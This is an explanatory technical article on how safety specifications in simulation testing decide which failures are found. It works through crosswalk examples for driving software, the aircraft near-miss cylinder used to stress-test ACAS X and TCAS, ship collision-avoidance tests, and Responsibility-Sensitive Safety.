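# Safety specifications in simulation testing: how the definition of "unsafe" decides which failures are found

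## What a safety specification is and how a tester uses it

Simulation testing means running a machine's control software inside a computer model of its surroundings to find out how it fails before anyone depends on it. Engineers test aircraft collision-avoidance logic, driving software, ships and robots this way because real-world trials are slow and can hurt people. A simulator can produce far more runs than anyone could watch, so the tester writes a rule, called the safety specification, that a computer applies to label each run safe or unsafe. The specification determines which runs are reported as failures. If the tester forgets a kind of harm, runs that contain it are labelled safe.

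A tester's first step is to write the safety specification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) puts this step before the choice of search algorithm, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, November 2026) also starts with how to formulate the problem. Most of the research effort, though, has gone into the algorithms.

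### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the machine or program whose safety the tester is checking. The *environment* is everything around it in the simulation, such as the road, the weather and other people. The *state* is the list of values, at one moment, of every variable the simulator tracks. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one run, $\mathbf{s} = [s_1, \ldots, s_T]$. A *disturbance* is anything the tester varies to provoke a failure. Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples.

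In a test of a car approaching a crosswalk, the state might hold the position and speed of the car and of one pedestrian. The tester controls the disturbances, which here are the pedestrian's movements and the amount of noise in the car's sensors, and the driving software responds. Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed, so only the disturbances can change the outcome. A function $f$, in practice the simulator itself, turns a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ into a trajectory, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. Each sequence also has a probability $p(\mathbf{x})$, which comes from expert judgement or from data. For example, a pedestrian is much more likely to stroll across than to sprint, stop suddenly and turn back.

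### The rule as a function and as a set

In its simplest form the specification is a function that takes a state and returns one of two labels:

$$\varphi : S \to \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$$

where $S$ is the set of all possible states. The same rule can take the form of a set, $E = \{s \in S : \varphi(s) = \text{unsafe}\}$, which collects every state the tester objects to. Anyone who has the function can work out the set, and anyone who has the set can check whether a state belongs to it. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, work with the set, as people at NASA's Ames Research Center who stress-test aircraft software. Programmers tend to write the function. In the testing package that Moss (2021), in *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, describes, the user has to supply a piece of code named `isevent` that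 returns true or false for the current state of the simulation, and the package has no opinion of its own about what a failure is. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* goes a step further and keeps the specification in a separate file beside the description of the traffic scenario. Edit that file, leave the car and the scenario alone, and the list of failures can change.

"Failure" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary engineering. In reliability analysis, a failure happens when an item can no longer perform a function it should, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. In simulation testing, a failure is a run that the specification labels unsafe. A car can produce one even when all its parts work, and may complete a test without one despite a dead sensor.

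The rule usually concerns the car and its surroundings together. "Do not hit pedestrians" makes no sense for software on its own, because the rule also refers to the pedestrians around the car. This is why *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), a paper on testing cars that steer by camera, rejects methods that check a neural network in isolation when the requirement applies to the whole system.

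### Five runs at a crosswalk

Here are five invented runs of the same car at the same crosswalk, with the results of applying three plausible rules to each.

| Run | Smallest gap | Car's speed at that moment | "Any contact" | "Gap under 0.5 m" | "Contact while the car is moving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A pedestrian walks into the stopped car | 0 m | 0 m/s | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 2. The car passes close to a pedestrian | 0.4 m | 11 m/s | safe | unsafe | safe |
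| 3. The car hits a pedestrian | 0 m | 8 m/s | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4. The car stops and blocks an ambulance | 3 m | 0 m/s | safe | safe | safe |
| 5. The car stops normally | 3 m | 0 m/s | safe | safe | safe |

All three rules flag the collision at 8 m/s, but they mostly disagree on the other runs. "Any contact" treats a pedestrian bumping into a parked car the same as a car running a pedestrian down, and it misses a car that passes within arm's reach of somebody at 40 km/h. "Gap under 0.5 m" flags both that near miss and the bump. "Contact while the car is moving" flags neither. Combining the last two rules into "gap under 0.5 m while the car is moving" would classify the first three runs correctly, but it would also flag a car creeping past a pedestrian in a crowded car park.

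No rule in the table flags the blocked ambulance, and with this simulator no rule could. If the state holds only the car and the pedestrian, runs 4 and 5 are the same list of numbers, so any rule must give them the same label. Someone has to add the ambulance to the simulation before anyone can write a rule about it. Coarse simulators can also miss failures. *SimFusion* (2026), which pairs a fast, rough driving simulator with a slow, detailed one, found that the rough one detected fewer failures because it modelled the world less faithfully.

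### Whole runs, and rules that need a memory

A rule about single states extends to a whole run. The run fails if any of its states is unsafe, that is, if $s_t \in E$ for some $t$.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, so a tester cannot check them from the current state alone. Suppose the car must stop at the line before it enters the crosswalk. In two runs, the car is in the crosswalk at 2 m/s, and every state variable has the same value in both. In the first run it stopped at the line five seconds earlier, but in the second it rolled straight through, so only the second breaks the rule. The tester can distinguish them by adding a variable $m$ to the state, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 once the car has stood still at the line. The unsafe set then contains every state in which the car is in the crosswalk and $m = 0$, so the tester can again check the rule one state at a time.

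Computer scientists call the added part an observer or a monitor. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania state that, with an observer, checking any safety property reduces to checking whether the system can reach a bad state. Brown University teaches the same construction as a small machine that runs alongside the system and has its own error states. For the stop line, the observer needs to store only one bit. Storing the entire history would also work in principle, but a history grows with every step, as Sitorus and colleagues note about programs that search for ship collisions.

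Clocks can go into the state in the same way, which lets a tester check rules with deadlines. No finite recording can show a violation of "The car must eventually let the ambulance through", because however long the car has stood there, it might move off in the next second. Theorists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness* property. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and one recorded run can refute it. Adding a ten-second deadline makes the ambulance rule a safety property, because a run in which the timer passes ten seconds is a counterexample. "Safety" in this technical sense has little to do with injury. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

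### Three tasks for one rule

Corso and colleagues write $\psi$ for the specification and treat it as the set of acceptable trajectories, so $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ means that the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ led to a failure. They then distinguish three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Falsification tools, which search for violations of a specification, typically stop at the first one they find, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), an account of a yearly contest between such tools. A broad rule can therefore leave more serious failures undiscovered. If "any contact" counts as unsafe, a search that first finds the pedestrian bumping into the stopped car ends there, without finding the collision at 8 m/s.

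*Most-likely failure analysis* adds the probabilities. Among all the disturbances that break the rule, the tester wants the most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues apply to safety-critical systems in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way to break the safety rule as written. If the rule forbids any contact between a car and a person, the search may well return a harmless run, because people probably bump into stationary cars more often than moving cars hit people.

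*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system breaks the rule when disturbances occur at their modelled rates:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over disturbances drawn from $p$. When failures are rare, estimating this average by counting them can take too many runs to be practical. In a runway example from Lipkis and Agogino, the known failure probability is about $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, so a tester drawing disturbances from $p$ would need about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to see one failure. Lipkis and Agogino sampled from a distorted environment in which failures were common and weighted each result to undo the distortion. With ten million runs, they estimated the probability at $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times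 10^{-13}$.

A precise estimate of failure probability is only as useful as the rule that defines failure. If pedestrians walk into the stopped car in one run per 1,000, and the car hits somebody in one run per 100,000, then counting any contact as a failure gives a probability of 0.00101. About 99% of those failures are harmless. An engineer who eliminated every real collision would lower the figure by only about 1%, and might reasonably conclude that the work had been wasted.

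### Why a search needs more than yes or no

Suppose a tester tries a thousand pedestrian movements and the rule labels every run "safe", including one where the pedestrian passed 6 m from the bumper and another where the gap was 0.6 m. Because both runs get the same label, the tester can't use the results to choose which movement to try next. If failures are rare, the tester can keep guessing at random indefinitely without finding one.

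Testers get around this with a *cost function* $c$, which gives each run a number that falls as the run gets closer to failure, and a *threshold* $\epsilon$. Corso and colleagues require the two to agree with the specification exactly:

$$c(\mathbf{x}) \geq \epsilon \iff f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi$$

A run is a failure if its cost $c$ is below the threshold $\epsilon$ and safe otherwise, so the search tries to minimize $c$. For "gap under 0.5 m", the cost can be the smallest gap in the run, with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The run at 0.6 m now scores far lower than the run at 6 m, and the search program can try small changes to the 0.6 m run. Another possible cost is time-to-collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course. A third is robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. AdaStress, NASA's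 software for adaptive stress testing, requires a failure criterion and also recommends a distance to failure.

A search for the most likely failure can minimise $c$ until it falls below the threshold, which means the search has found a failure. The search then minimises $-p(\mathbf{x})$ to move from that failure towards more probable ones.

Graded guidance finds more failures. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used a forecast of the car's next movements to pick out near misses in the CARLA driving simulator, then made small changes to the scenario around each one. Their method exposed about 129% more failures than a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. The gain comes from the forecast and the local search together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

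The cost function adds judgements that the specification does not contain. Suppose the specification counts "contact while the car is moving" as unsafe. Let $g$ be the gap in metres, negative when the simulated bodies overlap, and $v$ the car's speed in metres per second. The rule is broken when $g < 0$ and $v > 0$ at the same moment, so the smallest value of $\max(g, -v)$ over the run is a correct cost, with $\epsilon = 0$. The pedestrian who walks into the stopped car scores 0, and the near miss at 11 m/s scores 0.4. Both runs are safe under the rule, but a search that follows this cost will treat the harmless bump as closer to a failure than the near miss. The car that stopped in front of the ambulance scores 3, which steers the search away from the cautious stops where that problem occurs.

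Some testers deliberately add their own judgements to the score that guides the search for failures. Khandait and colleagues report a contest in which one benchmark is a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. Its entire specification is that altitude stay above zero for 15 seconds. The tool ATheNA searched for violations using a score that was half automatic and half a hand-written preference for a large initial roll and a small initial pitch. Because a mixed score like this need not match the specification, the organisers checked each submitted input against the original requirement.

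### Harmless runs flagged, harmful runs passed

A specification can fail by flagging harmless runs or by passing runs that caused or nearly caused harm. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls the corresponding mistakes in driving tests as a whole *false rejection* and *false acceptance*. In such tests, false rejection can also come from a scenario that no car could have handled, whatever the rule. False acceptance can come from a pass threshold so loose that the tester can't tell good driving from reckless driving that happened to end well. For example, the near miss at 11 m/s passes the "any contact" specification.

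A rule changed to flag fewer harmless runs tends to miss more harmful ones, and vice versa. A researcher at Toyota Research Institute of North America called "Never crash" an insufficient requirement for a car and asked what should come after the word "unless". Each exception removes some harmless runs from the list of failures but may also remove harmful ones. For example, "unless the car is stationary" excludes a collision in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car, but it also excludes one in which the car lurches into someone's path and stops just before they collide.

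The mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. When the rule flags a harmless run, an engineer can watch the replay, see a pedestrian bump into a parked car, and rewrite the rule. A harmful run that the rule passes is one of thousands that nobody has a reason to review. Testers discover these mistakes by checking a sample of the runs labelled safe, or after an accident.

Simulators also produce false failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same test in three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it appears in all of them, on the assumption that such a failure reveals a true defect in the driving software. This filters out physics glitches, but not false failures caused by a bad rule. If the rule counts any contact as unsafe, all three simulators would record a failure when a pedestrian walks into a stopped car,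 even though the car has no defect.

Engineers use two older terms, *verification* and *validation*, to separate meeting a rule from being safe. Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, and in the strict sense that Sitorus and colleagues use, it is a proof that covers every possible behaviour. Validation establishes that the system does what people need it to do in the place where they will use it. Corso and colleagues call their subject validation because it tests full prototypes in simulated operating conditions. The term overstates their methods a little, since all three of their formulas take $\psi$ as given, and a search using them cannot reveal that the requirement itself is wrong. Hollander's *spec bugs* (2025) uses its title phrase for requirements that fail to capture what people actually want, and suggests that they may be the biggest killer in AI-based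 autonomy. Hollander works for Foretellix, a company that sells testing tools, and the ranking is a practitioner's hunch. The crosswalk example shows how a requirement can fail in this way, since an engineer could prove that the car never touches anyone while moving, in any run the simulator can produce, and the ambulance would still be waiting behind it.

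## Aircraft collision avoidance: failure as a fixed separation distance

Engineers who test aircraft collision-avoidance systems have used the same definition of failure since the 1980s. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (about 30 m) apart vertically at the same moment. If $h$ and $v$ are the two distances in feet, the unsafe set is

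$$E = \{s : h(s) < 500 \ \text{and} \ v(s) < 100\}$$

This describes a flat cylinder around one aircraft, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet tall. A run fails if the other aircraft enters it.

Collision-avoidance systems track nearby aircraft and issue a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or level off, when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. The United States requires the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on turbine aircraft with more than 30 seats. Its successor, ACAS X, became an accepted standard in September 2018. TCAS follows hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X looks up the best advisory in a table that a computer optimised in advance (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

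### Where 500 feet and 100 feet come from

Mid-air crashes are too rare to be a practical measure of failure. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. Many simulators also treat an aircraft as a single point, so they cannot show whether two aircraft touched. Near misses happen more often, and a simulator can detect one from the positions of the two aircraft alone.

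*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces the 500-foot and 100-foot figures to a 1969 study group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which worked from about 4,500 near misses that pilots had reported the year before, using distances the pilots had estimated. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues give a more detailed history in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They write that the study group chose 500 feet in any direction, and that an FAA task force added the 100-foot figure in 1979 for critical cases, where only chance had prevented a crash. A 1983 safety study of TCAS then combined the two numbers into a cylinder. People who had worked on early TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that the size of the aircraft was a main consideration and the rounding of altimeter readings a minor one. Nobody seems to have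 written down a technical reason for making the horizontal limit five times the vertical one.

The aviation community has traditionally assumed at least ten near misses for every crash, and a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose both aircraft have a 100-foot wingspan and are 30 feet tall, and that near misses are spread evenly over the cylinder's width and height. The aircraft touch if they pass within 100 feet horizontally and 30 feet vertically, so the chance that a near miss is a crash is about $\frac{100}{500} \times \frac{30}{100} = 0.06$. For two drones 10 feet wide and 2 feet tall, that chance is 0.0004, or one crash in 2,500 near misses. Weinert and colleagues therefore proposed a smaller cylinder for drones, and found that 50 by 15 feet would bring the chance back to about 10% if most of the drones in the air were small.

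### Searching for the most likely near miss

Lee and colleagues stress-tested ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. They had compiled prototypes, so they could feed in sensor readings and read the resulting advisories but could not see the program's internal state. They built a simulator around the prototypes with models of the sensors, the pilots and the aircraft. Adaptive stress testing addresses one of the three testing tasks, finding the most likely failure.

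Much of the simulation was fixed. The sensors had no noise, and pilots followed every advisory perfectly, starting five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. The starting positions for each encounter came from a statistical model of US radar data and stayed the same throughout the search. The disturbances were the pilots' own climbs and descents before they began to follow an advisory, and their turns and speed changes throughout the encounter.

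The search program controls the simulator through three functions:

- *Initialize* puts the aircraft back at their starting positions.
- *Step* takes a random seed, uses it to draw the next second of pilot behaviour, and advances the simulation. It returns the likelihood of that behaviour, whether the aircraft are in $E$, and the miss distance.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run is over, either because a near miss has occurred or because the run has reached its limit of 50 steps.

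Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, list the same three functions as all that the method needs from a simulator, which is why testers could also apply it to cars. The program learns from a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in } E \\ -d & \text{if the run ends outside } E \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

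Here $R_E$ is a fixed reward for a near miss, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The *miss distance* $d$ is the straight-line distance between the aircraft when they are closest. Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among runs that end in a near miss, the most likely run scores highest.

For example, one near miss found by the search had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, whose logarithm is about −40. With $R_E = 0$, the value that Koren and colleagues use, its score would be about −40. A run in which the aircraft pass 518 feet apart loses 518 points for the distance alone. An improbable near miss therefore scores higher than an ordinary safe run, and the program can use the miss distance to identify which of two safe runs came closer. After finding a near miss, the program searches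 only for a more probable one. A direct hit and a pass at 490 by 90 feet receive the same $R_E$, so the search returns the pass if it requires less unusual flying.

Lee and colleagues chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. The search returns more often to branches that scored well, but also tries some it has rarely visited. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier moment by restarting and replaying them, even though the state of ACAS X is hidden.

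### The near misses it found

The search found a near miss in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 attempts on each. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. The starting positions were chosen to make trouble likely and the search then looked for the worst outcomes, so the 18% is not a failure probability. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a later prototype through about six million simulated encounters and estimated the probability of a near miss at $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, or about one in 5,700. The other 82 encounters in the search aren't proven safe, since it may have overlooked a near miss.

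Lee and colleagues grouped the near misses by hand. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but by the time the pilot responded, the aircraft was below the other one and climbed towards it. ACAS X then reversed its advisory, but the second delay in responding used up the remaining time. Other near misses involved very fast turns or descents, pilots who flew against an advisory before obeying it, or a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. The groups overlap because most near misses had more than one cause.

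In many of these runs, the pilots' flying contributed more to the failure than ACAS X did. Pilots rarely fly so aggressively, and the sudden manoeuvres were probably even rarer than the model predicted, because real pilots get an earlier warning of nearby traffic and the simulator left out the effect of that warning. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene sooner in such cases, but it would then have issued more alerts everywhere else. Lee and colleagues advised weighing the risk against the alert rate, and the 500-by-100-foot rule provides no way to do that.

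With three aircraft, the search found near misses in 25 of 100 encounters, including one with a clear fault in the software. The systems coordinate in pairs by sending each other instructions not to climb or not to descend. Occasionally all three aircraft received contradictory instructions, and all three pilots were advised to hold the same vertical rate. They obeyed and flew towards one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and both teams were working on it.

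### Failures that only the new system has

An airline that already flies with TCAS might care most about encounters that ACAS X would make worse. *Differential adaptive stress testing* searches for those. Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds. The pilots in the two copies behave identically until the systems give different advice, after which their behaviour can diverge too. The total score is

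$$G = r_1 - r_2 + \sum_t \left(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\right)$$

where $r_1$ is the final reward in the ACAS X copy, $r_2$ is the final reward in the TCAS copy, and $p_{1,t}$ and $p_{2,t}$ are the likelihoods of the disturbances in the two copies at step $t$. Each final reward is $R_E$ for a near miss and minus the miss distance otherwise. The highest scores go to likely runs in which ACAS X has a near miss while TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart.

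The cylinder is the same, but the verdicts change:

| With ACAS X | With TCAS | Testing ACAS X alone | Testing ACAS X against TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| near miss | near miss | failure | not a failure |
| near miss | no near miss | failure | failure |
| no near miss | near miss | not a failure | not a failure |

A search of 2,700 starting positions, keeping the ten best runs from each, found 28 runs, from 10 of the starting positions, in which ACAS X had a near miss and TCAS did not. This search used a newer prototype than the earlier one, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the kinds of encounter changed too. None of the published examples involves a pilot diving at passing traffic, presumably because TCAS cannot prevent those near misses either. The examples instead point to differences in design. In two, TCAS prevented the near miss by alerting the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts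 later, which avoids many unnecessary advisories but leaves pilots less time when an aircraft is turning hard or climbing fast. In another, TCAS gave no advisory and the aircraft passed safely, whereas ACAS X issued both pilots an advisory to level off, then strengthened it after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, which brought them back together.

With the roles reversed, the search found 39 runs in which only TCAS had a near miss, from 22 starting positions. In several, TCAS reversed its own advice, including one in which the aircraft crossed in altitude three times. The imbalance fits the Lincoln Laboratory simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near misses than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

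The relative definition is useful for checking whether an update has introduced new problems, but it misses problems that both versions share. For example, if the three-aircraft coordination fault made both TCAS and ACAS X send contradictory messages in an encounter, a differential search would discard that encounter, however likely it was.

### 490 feet and 510 feet

An encounter in which the aircraft pass 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically is a failure, because both distances are below their limits. At 510 by 90 feet, the horizontal distance is over the limit and the encounter is safe. The aircraft are only 20 feet further apart, which is less than the wingspan of almost any crewed aircraft. The FAA uses a different rule for incident reports, a separation of less than 500 feet in any direction, and the two rules disagree about some encounters:

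| Horizontal gap | Vertical gap | Straight-line distance | Simulation rule | 500 feet in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 ft | 90 ft | 498 ft | unsafe | unsafe |
| 510 ft | 90 ft | 518 ft | safe | safe |
| 499 ft | 99 ft | 509 ft | unsafe | safe |
| 0 ft | 110 ft | 110 ft | safe | unsafe |

In the last row, one aircraft passes directly over the other with 110 feet to spare, and the simulation rule labels the run safe.

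Miss distance, measured in a straight line, does not match the cylinder either. Encounters at 510 by 90 feet and 0 by 110 feet are each 10 feet from a near miss, but the first gets a penalty of 518 and the second only 110. The search therefore favors steering one aircraft over the top of another to trying a slightly closer pass to the side. A measure that matches the rule is the smallest value of $\max(h/500,\ v/100)$ during the run, which is below 1 only in a near miss. It gives 1.02 for the first encounter and 1.10 for the second.

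A simulator can also miss a failure that occurs between two time steps. Suppose two aircraft close at 500 knots, about 844 feet per second, and pass 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically. The path through the cylinder is only about 200 feet long, so the near miss lasts about a quarter of a second. A program that checks positions once a second would miss it about three times in four. In such cases, Weinert and colleagues accept estimates of the positions between steps.

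The distances also leave out much of what makes an encounter dangerous or disruptive. They are the same for two light aircraft at 100 knots each and for two large cargo jets at 30,000 feet, although the jets close much faster and their pilots have less time to correct a mistake. Hard manoeuvres don't count as failures either. A strengthened advisory can require a climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute, but a run with several of these advisories and reversals is still classed as safe as long as the aircraft stay out of the cylinder.

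The near-miss rule also does not count unnecessary alerts. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, TCAS issued 252,656 alerts and ACAS X issued 121,267, an improvement that does not affect the number of near misses. Katz and colleagues warn that nuisance alerts distract pilots and can make them distrust the system. A pilot who distrusts it may ignore a necessary advisory, but the simulated pilots in these stress tests always obey, so the tests could not show that harm under any rule.

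The designers of ACAS X optimised its table with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Evaluators measure alert rates separately from near misses. The stress test used only the near-miss rule, so some of the failures it found resulted from the designers' deliberate compromise between preventing collisions and limiting alerts.

### From aircraft to ships

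Sitorus and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The simulation contained the ship under test and two others, which the search program steered by choosing up to five new waypoints for each. The avoidance system was deliberately simple. It slowed the ship to half throttle and turned it to starboard, and could respond to only one threat at a time.

A run counted as a failure if the ship under test collided with another ship or strayed too far from its planned route for too long. The second condition covers a system that avoids collisions by taking its vessel far off course, which the aviation rule leaves out. A collision between the other two ships ended the run but did not count as a failure, because it gave no information about the system under test. An earlier version of the method, with only one hostile ship, had produced near-collisions but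 no collisions. Some of those runs might have counted as failures under a near-miss rule like the one for aircraft.

With two hostile ships, the trained search program caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance turn from starboard to port, it caused a collision in only 19. The program had been trained only against a ship that turned to starboard, so the drop does not show that turning to port is safer. After more training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of 100 situations with either one.

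These figures don't show how often ships would collide at sea. The reward discouraged abrupt turns, which kept the hostile ships' routes plausible, but it also encouraged those ships to steer an interception course. If one of them hit another ship, the collision counted under the rule as a failure of the ship that was hit.

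## A car at a crosswalk: every collision, or only improper driving

Counting a collision as a vehicle's failure tells its designers very little when the vehicle didn't cause it. Researchers faced this problem when they extended adaptive stress testing from aircraft to cars. In 2018, one team counted every collision between a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk as a failure. In 2019, a second team, which shared one member with the first, kept the crosswalk but counted only collisions in which the car had driven improperly. Both teams tested a simple driving model, so their results help show how a definition of failure affects a search but are a poor guide to the safety of today's self-driving cars.

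### Any collision counts

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019, first presented at a conference in 2018), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crosswalk on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. The car used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front. Someone crossing a road has almost no speed along it, so the car slows to a stop at the crosswalk. With nobody in the road, it aims for 25 miles per hour (about 11.2 m/s). It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that it was not a safe driver, and they wanted to show that adaptive stress testing could provoke bad driving.

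At each time step, the search program chose six numbers for each pedestrian. Two were the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four were errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The most probable value of every number was zero, so the most probable run had accurate sensors and a pedestrian who walked straight on.

The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

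where $d$ is the distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the run. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the six numbers are from their expected values, relative to how much each one normally varies. It stands in for probability, so a pedestrian who swerves hard loses more points than one who drifts slightly.

The 10,000-point penalty puts every miss far below the collisions that Koren and colleagues published, which scored between −1.7 and −161. The penalty of 1,000 points per metre serves the same purpose as the miss distance in the aircraft tests. In a 2020 summary of the method, Koren and colleagues list constants ten times larger for the same crosswalk, which increases the penalties but doesn't change the definition of a failure.

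The distance term may have pushed the search towards unhelpful collisions, because it uses the gap between car and pedestrian at the end of the run. A car that misses a pedestrian by 0.4 m and drives on for another 30 m gets a penalty of about 40,000 points, while a car that stops with a pedestrian 1 m from its bumper gets 11,000. The program therefore learns to bring pedestrians close to a stationary car, where a harmless bump can easily follow.

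Koren and colleagues tried three starting positions. The scores below are for the more efficient of their two search programs, which used a neural network. A score near zero means the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual.

| Start | Score of the collision found | Who was to blame, according to Koren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | −62 | the pedestrian |
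| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the car's lane | −1.7 | the car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides of the road | −52 | a pedestrian |

In the second row, the pedestrian walked straight ahead at an ordinary pace. The car reacted too late because it had ignored the pedestrian until they were in the road. Its designers could fix this fault by making the car take account of people beyond the kerb. In the other two rows, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues concluded that those collisions showed no fault for the designers to fix.

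The neural network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as Monte Carlo tree search in the first and third cases, and about 43% as many in the second, but both programs found collisions in which the same party was at fault. Koren and colleagues attributed this to their definition of failure, which included any collision. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, and noted that this would require a formal model of blame.

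### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, had already proposed such a model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, so it cannot guarantee that it will never be in an accident. RSS instead requires that the car never cause one. It formalises one interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

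RSS starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way, and should be careful where visibility is poor. A driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so.

The first rule leads to a *safe distance*. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ behind another at speed $v_f$. The worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car speeds up for a moment before its driver reacts. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

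$$d_{\min} = \left[ v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b$ is the minimum braking it must apply afterwards, and $b_f$ is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The fourth is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it stops. The brackets with a plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

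Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied this formula to a car and a pedestrian. They set $a$ to 0.1$g$ and both braking rates to 0.7$g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s², and used a response time of zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. For a car at 11.1 m/s approaching a stationary object, $v_f = 0$ and

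$$d_{\min} = \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 6.86} \approx 9.0 \text{ m}$$

With a response time of one second, the same car needs

$$d_{\min} = 11.1 + 0.49 + \frac{12.08^2}{2 \times 6.86} \approx 22.2 \text{ m}$$

A similar formula gives a safe distance to the side. Corso and colleagues chose a sideways braking rate of 0.05$g$, which makes the safe distance about 2 m for someone walking towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s.

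A situation is *dangerous* when the gaps along the road and to the side are both unsafe. A car that overtakes a cyclist with plenty of room to the side is not in a dangerous situation, even when it is level with the bicycle. In a dangerous situation, each road user must make a *proper response*, which depends on which gap became unsafe last. If the gap along the road did, the rear car must brake at the rate $b$ or harder once its response time is over. If the sideways gap did, both road users must stop moving sideways towards each other.

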